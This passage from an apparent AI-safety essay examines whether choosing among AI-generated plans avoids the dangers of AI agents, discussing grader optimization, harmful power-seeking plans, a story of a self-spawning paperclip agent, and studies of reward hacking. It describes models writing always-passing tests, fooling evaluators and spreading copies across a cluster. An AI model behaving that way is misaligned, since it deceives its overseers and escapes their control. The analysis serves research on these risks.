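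Some people have put their hopes in that remaining step. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps. The software finds a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison does not extend to plans in general. Travel time is easy to specify and a driver can look over a route, but it is much harder to specify what makes a plan for the whole world good, or to check the consequences of a plan that no human could have devised.

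Later writers developed two arguments along these lines, neither of which depends on the planner acting. The first is that a search for the highest-rated plan will find one that fools whoever or whatever rates the plans. The second is that most plans that would really achieve a difficult goal are harmful, so even a perfectly accurate judge of what works would recommend harmful plans.

### Two children and their mother

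Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the first argument in 2022, partly with Garrett Baker. It concerns an AI system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader, which is an evaluator in the sense used so far, rates them. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and the actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest estimate. Turner calls this grader optimization. If some plan would mislead the grader into giving it a higher estimate than any plan that doesn't mislead it could get, a sufficiently capable actor will find the misleading plan and prefer it.

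Turner illustrates this with two versions of a boy whose mother wants him to take school seriously. The first values working hard and behaving well. The second values doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and he predicts her ratings with a mental model of her. At first the two boys behave alike. Then the second boy discovers that plans score slightly better if they keep him near the gym teacher, because his mother's crush on the teacher biases her judgement. Much later, when he is far more intelligent than she is, he studies his model of her like a piece of software and finds that if he scribbles certain signs on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first boy may be just as intelligent, but he has no reason to scribble the signs, because doing so isn't hard work.

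Nobody has tampered with the mother. The signs on the blackboard are a bad input to an unchanged grader, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart. Turner says that the argument does not depend on tampering, and that the grader need not even exist. The grading rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while.

The boundary is less clear if the grader simulates people. Turner considers a grader that simulates a group of people who think about a plan for 5,000 years and then write down a number. Some plan might contain a sequence that impairs the simulated people and makes them stop early and write an enormous number. They would then change while judging the plan, like the AI judges that adopted a standard from the answer they were marking. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, answered that a sensible reader would not look at the plan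 for the first 4,999 years. Dai would spend that time on careful self-improvement, then return an error if the plan still seemed unsafe to evaluate. Turner thought this would fail unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust.

Misleading plans may be extremely rare and still decide the outcome. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. If one plan in 10¹⁵ misleads the grader, there are 100,000 misleading plans, and a search through every plan would evaluate all of them. A random draw of a hundred plans would have only about a 10⁻¹³ chance of including one. Nobody can list 10²⁰ plans, but a directed search can find rare ones without listing them all. Kwa and colleagues used such a search to find a high-scoring string that sampling would never have produced.

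Decision theorists call this problem the optimizer's curse, and the lodger faced a mild form of it with the ten ordinary rooms. The usual correction is to trust extreme estimates less, but this relies on a model of the noise. Turner points out that a search over a wide enough space will find the places where that model is wrong too.

Turner agreed with a reader that the argument does not apply to every grader. A grader cannot be fooled if it gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. Searching all possible plans for the one it scores highest is safe but pointless, because the designer had to know that plan already. Turner's claim is about graders meant to identify good plans that their designers could not have written. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence,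 and about 90% confident that they would not do so even if the grader were somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

### Whether direct values avoid the problem

Turner's remedy is to build a system that values diamonds, not ratings of diamonds. Such a system still compares plans. Turner describes usually considering at most three plans before choosing one, with most of the work going into the habits of thought that bring those three to mind. A person who picks the most appealing of three ways to spend a day with a brother is using a grader but not optimizing for its output. Charles Foster, who defended this view in the comments, added that a reflective planner can consider what would happen if it used a given method to generate plans, and would avoid rating every possible plan because it would foresee that this leads to a plan that fools it.

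Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the same difficulty returns when developers try to instill the values. If an AI in training puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and deceives the trainers into rewarding it, they may have produced a system that sincerely values pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for wanting pretty, transparent rocks, it may fill the universe with quartz. Shah also imagines a third child, who values doing things that take hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah thinks that considering only two or three plans is no protection either, because those plans are certainly not random, so something has already selected them.

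Steven Byrnes made a similar point about perspective. The programmer's concept of "diamonds" may differ from the grader's, and equally from that of an AI with direct values. In either case the programmer sees the system exploit an edge case, although the AI with direct values sees only a clever way of making diamonds. Byrnes thought that Turner's objection was really to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and added a definition of grader optimization, which requires that the grader's output be the main or only thing the actor optimizes. A planner that merely includes a grader doesn't count.

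Dai doubted that even the right direct values protect against misleading plans. People have direct values, and they still join cults and invent destructive ideologies, sometimes while honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society would have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and might come across dangerous ones as often. Dai suggested working out what correct reasoning is, so that an AI could think any thought safely. In a later interview with Forethought, a research organization, Dai discussed whether this problem, known as metaphilosophy, has to be solved before people can trust AIs with questions about the long-run future. Dai also expected a system that maximizes to beat one that doesn't in a fair competition. Turner disagreed, arguing that a maximizer wastes effort defending its evaluator against its own search.

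Foster argued for direct values on the grounds that they require one step where grader optimization requires two. Developers using direct values have to get the AI to base its decisions on diamonds, while those using grader optimization have to get it to base its decisions on the grader's output and also build a grader that it cannot exploit. Shah did not accept that two steps are necessarily harder than one, since that depends on how hard each is, and noted that a grader only has to be robust enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors. By the end, Turner summarized the dispute as being about how hard it is to get good behavior from a grader-optimizer. Turner considered it very hard and thought that Shah considered it merely hard.

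One of Shah's safeguards bears directly on interventions. It has the planner apply its present standard to the outcome it predicts, instead of predicting what rating the grader will give once the plan is under way. One possible plan is to study the grader's code until one finds an arithmetic error that turns its output into infinity. This plan is worthless by the present standard because it makes no diamonds, but no plan is better by the predicted future rating. Using the present standard keeps the grader's part of w at its undisturbed state w₀, whereas using the predicted rating lets the plan change it. So a planner can foresee the results of tampering without being rewarded for it. The death-certificate plan would survive this safeguard, however, if the ministry's present standard is the recorded figure.

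Turner and Shah were arguing about how to build a mind, and most of their disagreement concerns training. For someone who selects plans, Turner's argument shows only that the harder one searches and the wider the space, the more the evaluator's errors decide the result. This is a reason to distrust the top-rated plan, but it doesn't show that it is dangerous, since a plan the evaluator overrates may simply fail to make diamonds.

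### Plans that work and do harm

The second argument supplies the danger. Its best-known statement is a dialogue by Raemon, a LessWrong writer, *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases real conversations with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It asks the reader to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Nobody has chosen or done anything yet. The argument then proceeds in four steps:

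1. Most plans do not work at all.
2. Most of those that might work involve gaining resources and power, because power is useful for nearly everything. They also involve consequentialism, which here means choosing each step by its expected results.
3. Most ways of gaining power are hostile to human values. A few words are enough to specify "get more resources", but human values are complicated, so a plan that respects them has to meet many more conditions.
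4. An oracle that is asked for a plan likely to work will therefore probably give a hostile one, however honest and transparent it is.

The third step can be put in terms of bits. A random plan has about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of meeting a condition that takes k bits to specify. If requiring a plan to respect human values as well as cure cancer adds 40 bits, about one in a trillion of the plans that cure cancer is acceptable. The 40 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real number.

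In the dialogue, Wentworth attributes the problem to "the actual raw difficulty of the search" rather than to the AI that decides or acts. If he is right, taking away an AI's ability to act would remove very little of the danger, because its plan would still be dangerous to follow.

In an online debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021 about how hard alignment would be, Richard Ngo suggested that an AI would be less dangerous if its work consisted of "solving intellectual problems" rather than achieving outcomes. Yudkowsky replied, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." He added that if a powerful and unaligned mind has outputs that can start dangerous chains of events, it doesn't matter whether the comments in its code call the work intellectual.

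Yudkowsky's remark is true, but it doesn't settle the question, because it applies equally to outputs that aren't selected for their effects, such as a counterfactual oracle's answers. It has more force for plans, because a planner ranks them by their effects. But the top-ranked plan might have the effects people want, so the remark implies that a highly ranked plan is harmful only when combined with the second and third steps of Raemon's argument.

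### What "most plans" means

Whether most working plans are harmful depends on how one counts them. Suppose a plan is any text of up to a million characters. A plan that leaves half the text free can then appear in an enormous number of versions that differ only in irrelevant details. Counting whole texts therefore gives far more weight to plans whose essential descriptions are short. This favors Wentworth's conclusion, because "gain power, then work out the rest" is short. If one instead counts broad strategies, such as funding trials, screening more people or seizing control of every laboratory, each counts once, and the harmful ones are not automatically the majority. The dialogue gives no reason to prefer either way of counting.

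Whether most plans are dangerous also doesn't determine whether the plan most likely to succeed is dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 plans would probably cure cancer. If 990 are harmless and succeed with a probability of 90%, and ten involve seizing power and succeed with a probability of 99%, then a working plan drawn at random is harmful only about 1% of the time, but the plan most likely to succeed is harmful. If instead 990 are harmful and succeed with a probability of 80%, and ten are harmless and succeed with a probability of 95%, then a random draw is nearly always harmful, but the plan most likely to succeed is safe.

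A comment on the dialogue gives a reason to worry more about the ranking. An oracle looking for the plan most likely to win a chess game against a grandmaster would consider the chance that its user plays badly or has a heart attack. Its best plan might therefore begin with the user asking the grandmaster how a recent trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the user knows about an affair there and deliberately loses. Good chess would probably have been enough, but the blackmail ranks higher because it removes the last few percent of risk, and more control over the surroundings can nearly always remove a little more. This suggests that asking for any plan with a decent chance of success is safer than asking for the best one. It would be no safer if nearly all the plans with a decent chance were harmful, so the number of harmful plans still matters.

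### What a trained generator writes

No real system draws plans evenly from the space of all texts. A system that chose each character at random from 26 letters and a space would have about a 2 × 10⁻²⁹ chance of beginning with a given 20-character phrase. Language models write grammatical plans on nearly every attempt, so their output is nothing like an even sample of that space. They learned from texts by people, and the cancer plans that people write usually involve grant applications and clinical trials. The share of harmful plans among all possible plans is therefore a poor guide to the probability that a generator produces one, which is the p in the best-of-n bound.

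But this reply is incomplete, because the person who asks for a plan will keep only the plans that seem likely to work. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans a generator writes is a harmful plan for gaining power, and the rest are ordinary. Suppose also that the goal is so difficult that an ordinary plan works once in a million times, while a harmful one works once in ten. Each draw then has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing an ordinary plan that works and a 10⁻⁵ chance of producing a harmful plan that works, so about 91% of the working plans are harmful. If ordinary plans worked 1% of the time, the harmful share would be about 0.1%.

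The generator is the same in both cases, but the result depends on how far ordinary methods fall short of the goal, so Raemon's argument can be right about some goals and wrong about others. Training can also raise or lower p. Rewarding a generator for plans that work would make effective plans more common, whether or not they are harmful. Rewarding it for plans that look reasonable should make openly hostile plans rarer, but Raemon says in the dialogue that it isn't obvious whether this helps, because the generator might instead learn to write hostile plans that look reasonable.

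No experiment has yet settled these questions for plans of this size. The argument and the replies to it rely on imagined lists, and the percentages above only show which quantities an experiment would have to measure.

### From a chess game to the galaxy

Ngo's reply, in a comment on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, was to take the whole text and replace "cure cancer" with other tasks:

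- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure in each case, but its conclusion is plainly false for A, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. Ngo thought it very likely false for B and probably false for C, and was willing to concede it for I. Some feature of the task must therefore determine whether the conclusion holds. The dialogue does not identify that feature, but assumes that curing cancer is one of the dangerous tasks. Ngo added that people need a lot of agency (roughly, the ability to pursue goals in the world on their own initiative) to do this kind of research, but are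 also badly suited to abstract thought. Machines that are less agentic than people already beat them at chess and might one day beat them at curing cancer.

One reader proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it, whereas founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the real world. Ngo found this sensible except for where it drew the line between safe and dangerous tasks. The proposal doesn't show whether danger begins with tasks half as hard as founding the company or only with tasks ten times as hard.

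Other readers tried to show that even the easy tasks are unsafe. A person who had to win at chess would get a copy of Stockfish, a leading chess program, rather than study the game. A very powerful optimizer might drug the grandmaster. Manipulating people into raving about a bad poem might be easier than writing a good one. The easiest way to own a billion-dollar company could be to start a modest software firm and then cause hyperinflation.

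Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer is dangerous whatever one asks of it, but thought such examples didn't help answer the relevant question, which was what the *first* AI able to do a given task would be like. By analogy, humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is general but better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. An AI could instead be much better at science than at taking over the world. Ngo expected this reasoning to stop being useful once systems become capable enough to take over even though it isn't their strength.

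Yudkowsky considered the two abilities much harder to separate. In the 2021 conversation, he and Ngo discussed the example of a system trained to drive only red cars, which could still drive blue ones because both tasks use the same skills. Yudkowsky argued that, similarly, people prove theorems with mental machinery that evolved for making handaxes and dealing with one another, and that someone who understood that machinery would expect mathematical ability to carry over to manipulating people.

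Yet Yudkowsky made an exception for the case where the world could be saved by a machine-readable proof of a single theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. He thought there might be a fairly safe way to get such a proof, by trying to build a shallow mind that memorized a vast number of proof patterns and searched very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure that this would work, and he denied that helping to solve alignment, Ngo's task H, resembles proving such a theorem.

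### The Riemann test

One of the harder tasks on Ngo's list, proving the Riemann hypothesis, has since been done. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a certain function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking language Lean, and there was no human-readable paper.

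In Alpöge's account, the human supplied the direction and Claude supplied much of the technical mastery. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. The argument is based on one by Sergei Stepanov, which solves an analogous problem for functions instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on counting a zero several times over, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced this step with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed its length. Alpöge writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced" its human partner. A written version came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code.

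The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean source files can run code while a computer compiles them, so in principle a "proof" could attack its checker. The communities therefore ran the final checks on an exported file that contained only the proof and could not execute anything. It was an inert option in the sense used here. (A later section discusses how far machine-checked proofs can make selection safe.)

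For task C, then, Ngo's guess was right. People searched for a solution to one of the hardest problems in mathematics and selected a proof that included no scheme for gaining power. More power can make a plan to cure cancer work better, because the plan works by changing hospitals, patients and budgets. Extra computers may help someone find a proof, but its validity doesn't depend on who controls them or on changing anything in the world.

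Finding the proof did take resources, and some of Ngo's critics had expected a general AI to acquire them before working on the problem. In this case, Alpöge provided months of expert guidance and Anthropic provided the model, so the success doesn't show what a system would do if it were short of resources and had to find its own.

The proof also came from a different kind of system than either side had hoped for in 2021. Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and advises people, not a shallow mind filled with patterns of proof, and it can work with little supervision. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in August 2026, working largely on their own for eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. This counts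 somewhat against Ngo's hope that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much less agentic than people. It also counts against the view that a general and fairly agentic system cannot do such work without disaster.

Guidance seems to have mattered. Anthropic reports that an earlier request to settle the Riemann hypothesis failed but yielded a lesser result. Claude offered to write up that result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. One success after one failure is a small sample, and both accounts come from the company that makes the model.

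The other tasks on the list differ from C in what it takes to recognize a solution. Whether a text proves the Riemann hypothesis depends on the text alone. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that mathematicians would probably accept the proof, once verified, before anyone understood it. This is reasonable because a proof has to meet only one condition, which a machine can check. If an AI wrote a 17-million-line plan for curing cancer that nobody understood, no program could confirm that it would work, and even if it were guaranteed to work, people would not know what else it would do. The proof therefore gives little evidence about tasks D to H. For H, people might be able to separate out parts that are as checkable as a theorem, but somebody would still have to judge whether those parts described the system that a developer was actually building.

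### Reading a plan before using it

Raemon's dialogue considers the obvious precaution of reading each plan and rejecting the hostile ones, but raises two doubts. Readers may be unable to tell which plans are hostile, and they may have to read a great many before they reach a good one.

These doubts reinforce each other. Suppose a reader approves 90% of good plans and mistakenly approves 1% of bad ones. If half the plans are good, about 99% of the approved plans are good. If one plan in a hundred is good, the reader approves a plan after reading about 53 on average, and that plan is good less than half the time. If one in a million is good, only about one approved plan in 11,000 is good. The same reader therefore protects very well against a generator whose plans are mostly good, but hardly at all against the list that Raemon and Wentworth imagine.

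The calculation also assumes that the bad plans were not selected for their ability to pass. If the search ranks plans by how likely the reader is to approve them, Turner's argument applies to the reader, and the 1% error rate from ordinary plans no longer holds for the top-ranked plans. The danger is greatest when both arguments apply, because a wide search for approval finds the plans that the reader misjudges, and if the goal is hard enough, many of those may be harmful as well as useless.

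Shah mainly suggests showing the reader more than the finished plan. If the plan is to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, the reader can't tell from the text what the sequence is for, but whoever or whatever composed the plan presumably had a reason for including it. A reader who could see the reasoning behind the plan, or even how training had shaped the planner, could judge the plan much better. This requires the visible reasoning to be what actually produced the plan.

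Readers can also get help from AI models. On the day Alpöge released the code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Specialists would normally need months to check 940 pages of new mathematics, so this help can make finding faults much faster. But finding no problems would not have certified the draft the way the Lean checkers certified the code.

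Even the Lean checkers could have been a weak point. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that as AI-written proofs grew, some people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked, but responded to the worry by writing a checker with its own proof of correctness. That was possible because the rules of logic are few and exact. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for what a plan may do to a hospital system or an economy. A plan may also call for building and running further AI agents, whose decisions cannot be read in the plan itself.

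## How a single choice can become continuing control

A board that appoints a chief executive chooses once, from a shortlist, and the person it chooses then makes decisions for years. Some writers on AI risk expect something similar to become normal as AI systems grow more capable, so that choosing an answer would amount to letting a machine act. This could happen because the chosen output is itself an agent, a plan needs an agent to carry it out, a developer repeats the selection many times, or the search has to direct its own steps to be efficient. In each case, either selection itself has become control, or the system has gained a controller at a point that people can identify, and they might be able to leave that controller out.

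### A better way to get paperclips

Veedrac's story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes an agent that arises from a system built only to answer questions. The system is a text predictor with no wants and no memory between calls, and each call is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. Its builder needs a lot of paperclips by the next day and asks for the best way to get them. The model's first answer is to buy them online. The builder asks for a better way, and the model outputs a short script. The script calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code without showing it to anyone.

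The builder reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the builder had run it. The script might have crashed, since the model had made up the command for calling itself, or it might have placed a dozen orders. But one of the calls might also have detected that nothing was coordinating the others and output a suggestion to tell later calls how much time was left. To do this, the next call would have to rebuild the parent program, and it could then change it in other ways. In the story, copies spread across the local computer cluster using a login command from the shell's history. One branch starts saving its results in a database, overtakes the rest and shuts them down.

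All of this can happen without the model wanting anything. It proposed the script because training had made it good at answering questions, and a program that keeps trying things is a good answer to many of them. Veedrac therefore thinks the danger comes from optimality, meaning great skill at general tasks, which does harm through agents. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, because it could suggest calling a different model.

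Veedrac counts even the first script as an agent, but the script is barely a controller. It requests ideas once, then runs the code for each in turn, regardless of the results. It would place the second order even if the first had succeeded. Control begins only when later versions measure the time and record what has worked.

Today's coding agents are also loops around a model, but developers write the loops on purpose. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) warns that endlessly retrying without a real check achieves little, because it gives the model no new information. It recommends checking the work on every turn and separating the part that produces the work from the part that checks it. By this standard the paperclip script is badly designed, and a better version would be more of a controller. A model proposing an agent is also less surprising than it was in 2022, since companies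 now deliberately deploy agents, as Anthropic did with the team that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

A reader of the story objected to the idea that planning comes first and agency enters only when someone carries out the plan, because in practice one also has to think while carrying it out. The reader accepted that an oracle and an agent differ very little as capability becomes unlimited, but thought that reasoning from this limit gives a confusing picture of realistic systems. Veedrac replied that the story has no advance plan because the model produces each step on demand, and that being able to think of a good next step is different from being the agent that takes it.

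This reply is fair to the story, but it also preserves the distinction between selecting and intervening that the story seems to erase. Writing and reading the script did not change w, the state of the evaluator and the world, but running it would have. Veedrac acknowledges that the actual ending can count in favour of systems that aren't agents, because an agent that wanted its code to run would have been harder to refuse. The system gains a controller when somebody runs the script. Greater capability makes the script more likely to work, and when a coding agent runs its own output automatically, nobody decides whether to run it.

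### Plans too large to write down

Thinking during execution may be unavoidable. A comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. Suppose a research project consists of 20 experiments with three possible results each, and the best next step depends on all the results so far. A complete plan has to cover 3²⁰ sequences of results, about 3.5 billion, but only one will occur. A researcher who waits for each result has to think only 20 times. The commenter calls reasoners a way of compressing plans. Planning for every branch would also mean working out the new concepts each possible surprise might call for.

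According to the comment, an oracle asked for a plan to do something hard can therefore return only one of these:

- "No plan found", which is useless.
- A report that it has run out of memory and time, which is also useless.
- A plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold. People then have to make sure that this reasoner is safe.
- A request to receive observations as they come in and give one action at a time. The oracle is then the reasoner, and calling it an oracle only makes people feel safer than they are.

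The commenter concedes that curing cancer might not need a plan of this kind, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough. But the commenter knows of no "pivotal act" (one that would change humanity's strategic position) that looks that easy.

The comment also gives a reason to doubt that an oracle could supply the reasoner. Designing a working mind is hard, so the first adequate one would probably come from a more active system that was already a capable mind. That obstacle is mostly gone, because a plan written today can name an existing AI model. But the comment also warns that the goals of a mind produced by training may be hard to identify or to separate from the rest of the mind, and that warning still applies.

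Other readers tested the argument on chess. One thought an AI might find unnoticed regularities in one expert's play and write readable instructions that gave a weak player an even chance of beating that expert once. A chess player doubted this because the game depends heavily on calculating from the position on the board. Another reader considered memorizing lines that nearly force the opponent's replies. If each of 40 replies is 98% predictable, the whole line occurs only about 45% of the time.

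dxu, in *dxu's shortform*, connects the argument to goals. On this account, a system represents a goal when it is easier to specify the outcome than to specify which paths towards it are acceptable. In tic-tac-toe, a few rules are enough to play perfectly without any search. As the environment grows more complex, reasoning about outcomes generally beats fixed rules unless it takes too much computation, and in practice a mixture does best. dxu treats the crossover point as an open question, but thinks that the long-term results many AI researchers hope for lie beyond it.

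The argument shows that a plan for an unpredictable world has to include something that reacts, though not necessarily a powerful mind. A thermostat handles any sequence of temperatures with one rule, and a plan for medical trials can leave surprises to the doctors who run them. A plan needs an AI that reasons along the way only if rules and people are too slow or not good enough, which is more likely for harder goals. Choosing a plan with such an AI is still a single selection, but it resembles the board's choice of chief executive, because most of the decisions come later and someone reading the plan may learn little about them.

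Asking for one action at a time is a different case. In one reader's example, a chess oracle tells its user to move a pawn, look at the board and ask for another plan. Each answer is a separate selection, but the oracle and the user together form a controller. How dangerous this is depends on how the oracle chooses its answers. If it chooses them to bring about a certain result, it will change them to get around whatever people do to prevent that result. A counterfactual oracle's forecasts don't change in this way, even if someone consults it every morning. The user can also stop asking, which is a real safeguard at one question a day but a weak one if a program asks a thousand questions a second.

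### Best-of-64, four times over

A developer can extend one selection to future outputs by training the generator to imitate the selected outputs. Researchers call this best-of-n distillation, and it saves money because the trained model needs only one draw instead of n. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the trained model reproduces the original's best-of-n outputs, taking the best of n from it is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original.

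One round can multiply the probability of an answer by at most n. The next round starts from the new probability, so after k rounds an answer with initial probability p has probability at most n^k · p. For n = 64 and k = 4, the maximum factor is 64⁴ = 16,777,216, although four rounds take only 256 draws per question. Sessa and colleagues suggest using a small n, such as 2, and 24 rounds of best-of-two allow the same factor.

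The table follows an exploit that starts with a one-in-a-million probability and outscores every other answer. The calculation assumes that the generator learns to imitate its winning answers perfectly.

| Rounds of best-of-64 | Equivalent n | Probability of the exploit | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.0064% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.41% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 262,144 | 23% | 11.5 |
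| 4 | 16,777,216 | over 99.99% | 15.6 |

Testing a few hundred answers after the first round would almost certainly find nothing. Yu and colleagues remark that best-of-n stays close to the original model unless n grows exponentially, and repeated distillation makes n grow exponentially.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that if nothing holds the process back, the generator eventually produces only the highest-scoring answers. If exploits score highest, it produces only exploits. If the developer mixes some of the original model back in after each round, the process can instead settle on a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the original.

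Real training doesn't imitate perfectly, so the outcome can be better or worse than the table suggests. If the developer draws 64 answers to each of 10,000 questions, the exploit has about a 47% chance of appearing at least once in the first round. If it doesn't appear, the generator has no example to imitate. If it does, the generator may learn the trick from one question and apply it to many others, and the exploit's probability can then rise faster than the bound allows. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their method resists reward hacking better than standard reinforcement learning because it uses only the ranking of answers. An exploit with a very high score gains no more than one that barely wins, although barely winning is enough to produce the results in the table.

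A developer may also keep using best-of-n after training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a generator to do well when someone takes the best of its n answers. This could hide exploits from testers. Suppose 5% of single answers are exploits that outscore everything else. The best of 64 is then an exploit about 96% of the time, so making exploits more common would barely raise the training score, and a tester who samples single answers would see mostly honest ones.

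Reinforcement learning does something similar without separate rounds. If r is the reward and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior, training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) calls this description well established and cites earlier work showing that such training amplifies behavior already present in the model.

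Experiments support this. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that records both whether an answer passes the tests and whether its mathematics is correct. When 1% of the examples in a model's fine-tuning data showed reward hacking, the model learned it, and the hacking resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. In coding tasks described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an answer could define the test function used to check it. After the model discovered this during training, 49.8% of its answers combined a wrong solution with a test that always passed, under the same kind of instruction it had trained with. This is tampering because the answer supplies its own evaluator. Extra training designed to stop habits spreading between contexts suppressed the behavior and kept the gain in accuracy.

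Scores can also rise or hold steady while results get worse, even without tampering. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a search agent trained with a reward that gave partial credit. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that this can happen even if every accepted update is a real improvement on a fixed test. Suppose a program can solve 20 tasks, but so slowly that it exceeds the time limit on all of them and scores zero. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. The score rises by one each time, so a careful gatekeeper accepts the update. After ten updates the program scores 10, but the number of tasks it can solve at any speed has fallen from 20 to 10. The proof doesn't involve an adversary or a program that reasons about itself. If people care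 only about what the program can solve within the time limit, the updates have done no harm.

In all these cases, each round selects answers for their score in that round, not for their effect on the next one. Repetition makes selection far more powerful but doesn't turn it into control, in the sense of steering towards a later result. Demski similarly treats natural selection as repeated selection effects.

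The difference shrinks when the evaluator learns from the generator. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a model that earned reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Over a long training run, the reward jumped while accuracy collapsed. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The majority vote was the evaluator, and every update changed how the model would vote next time. In the earlier notation, x in one round altered w for the next. This is the kind of feedback a controller has, though nothing was aiming at the eventual result.

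Outside information can break the loop. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, the model learned to get "Yes" answers from the evaluator for wrong solutions, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Providing the correct answers for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Stopping training early also prevented it but left the evaluator just as vulnerable to manipulation.

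Repeated selection also comes closer to control when candidates can shape later rounds. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed, handwritten procedure gave agents their instructions for each rewrite. In the new system, each candidate contains one program that does the task and another that modifies candidates, and the modifying program can also rewrite itself. It can read the archive of earlier candidates and their scores, and it is given the number of rounds remaining, so it can propose changes that will help only many generations later. The candidates developed persistent memory and ways of tracking their own performance. The researchers also took candidates that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots and applied them to grading Olympiad mathematics. The modifying program accounted for nearly all of the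 benefit.

Selection produced a program that plans for later rounds, and such a program is a controller. But the researchers fixed the evaluation, the underlying language model and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which candidates to modify next. The candidates could therefore influence what the system tried but not how success was measured. The paper says a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify those parts too, and reports preliminary results on changing the rule for choosing candidates.

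### Deciding what to measure next

An efficient search has to use its early results to guide its later steps, even if it returns a single answer and never repeats. Suppose the lodger now has a thousand rooms to choose from, but the landlord charges for every reading and the lodger can afford only twenty. Measuring rooms at random would waste most of those readings. The lodger might take one reading on each of several floors, notice that the upper floors are warmer, and take the remaining readings there. Each reading uses up some of the money and affects which reading is worth taking next.

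*Selection vs Control* describes this as a controller inside a search. Each choice of what to test matters because each evaluation uses resources that cannot be recovered. The controller's goal is to find what the search is looking for quickly. It may model how scores vary across the option space, as Demski notes some real algorithms do, and use a second search to plan its next test. The balance between selection and control depends on the resources each evaluation requires. If evaluations required none, the search could check every option and would need no steering. If each required infinite resources, the search would have to produce one option without testing any, which Demski regards as pure control.

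Recent program searches have moved in this direction. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) divides its population of programs into groups and puts a persistent language-model agent in charge of each. Between formal evaluations, the agents design and run their own experiments, and the researchers compare the results with those of a matched version that runs no experiments. *Organon* (2026) surveys other systems that use the record of a search to decide how to continue it.

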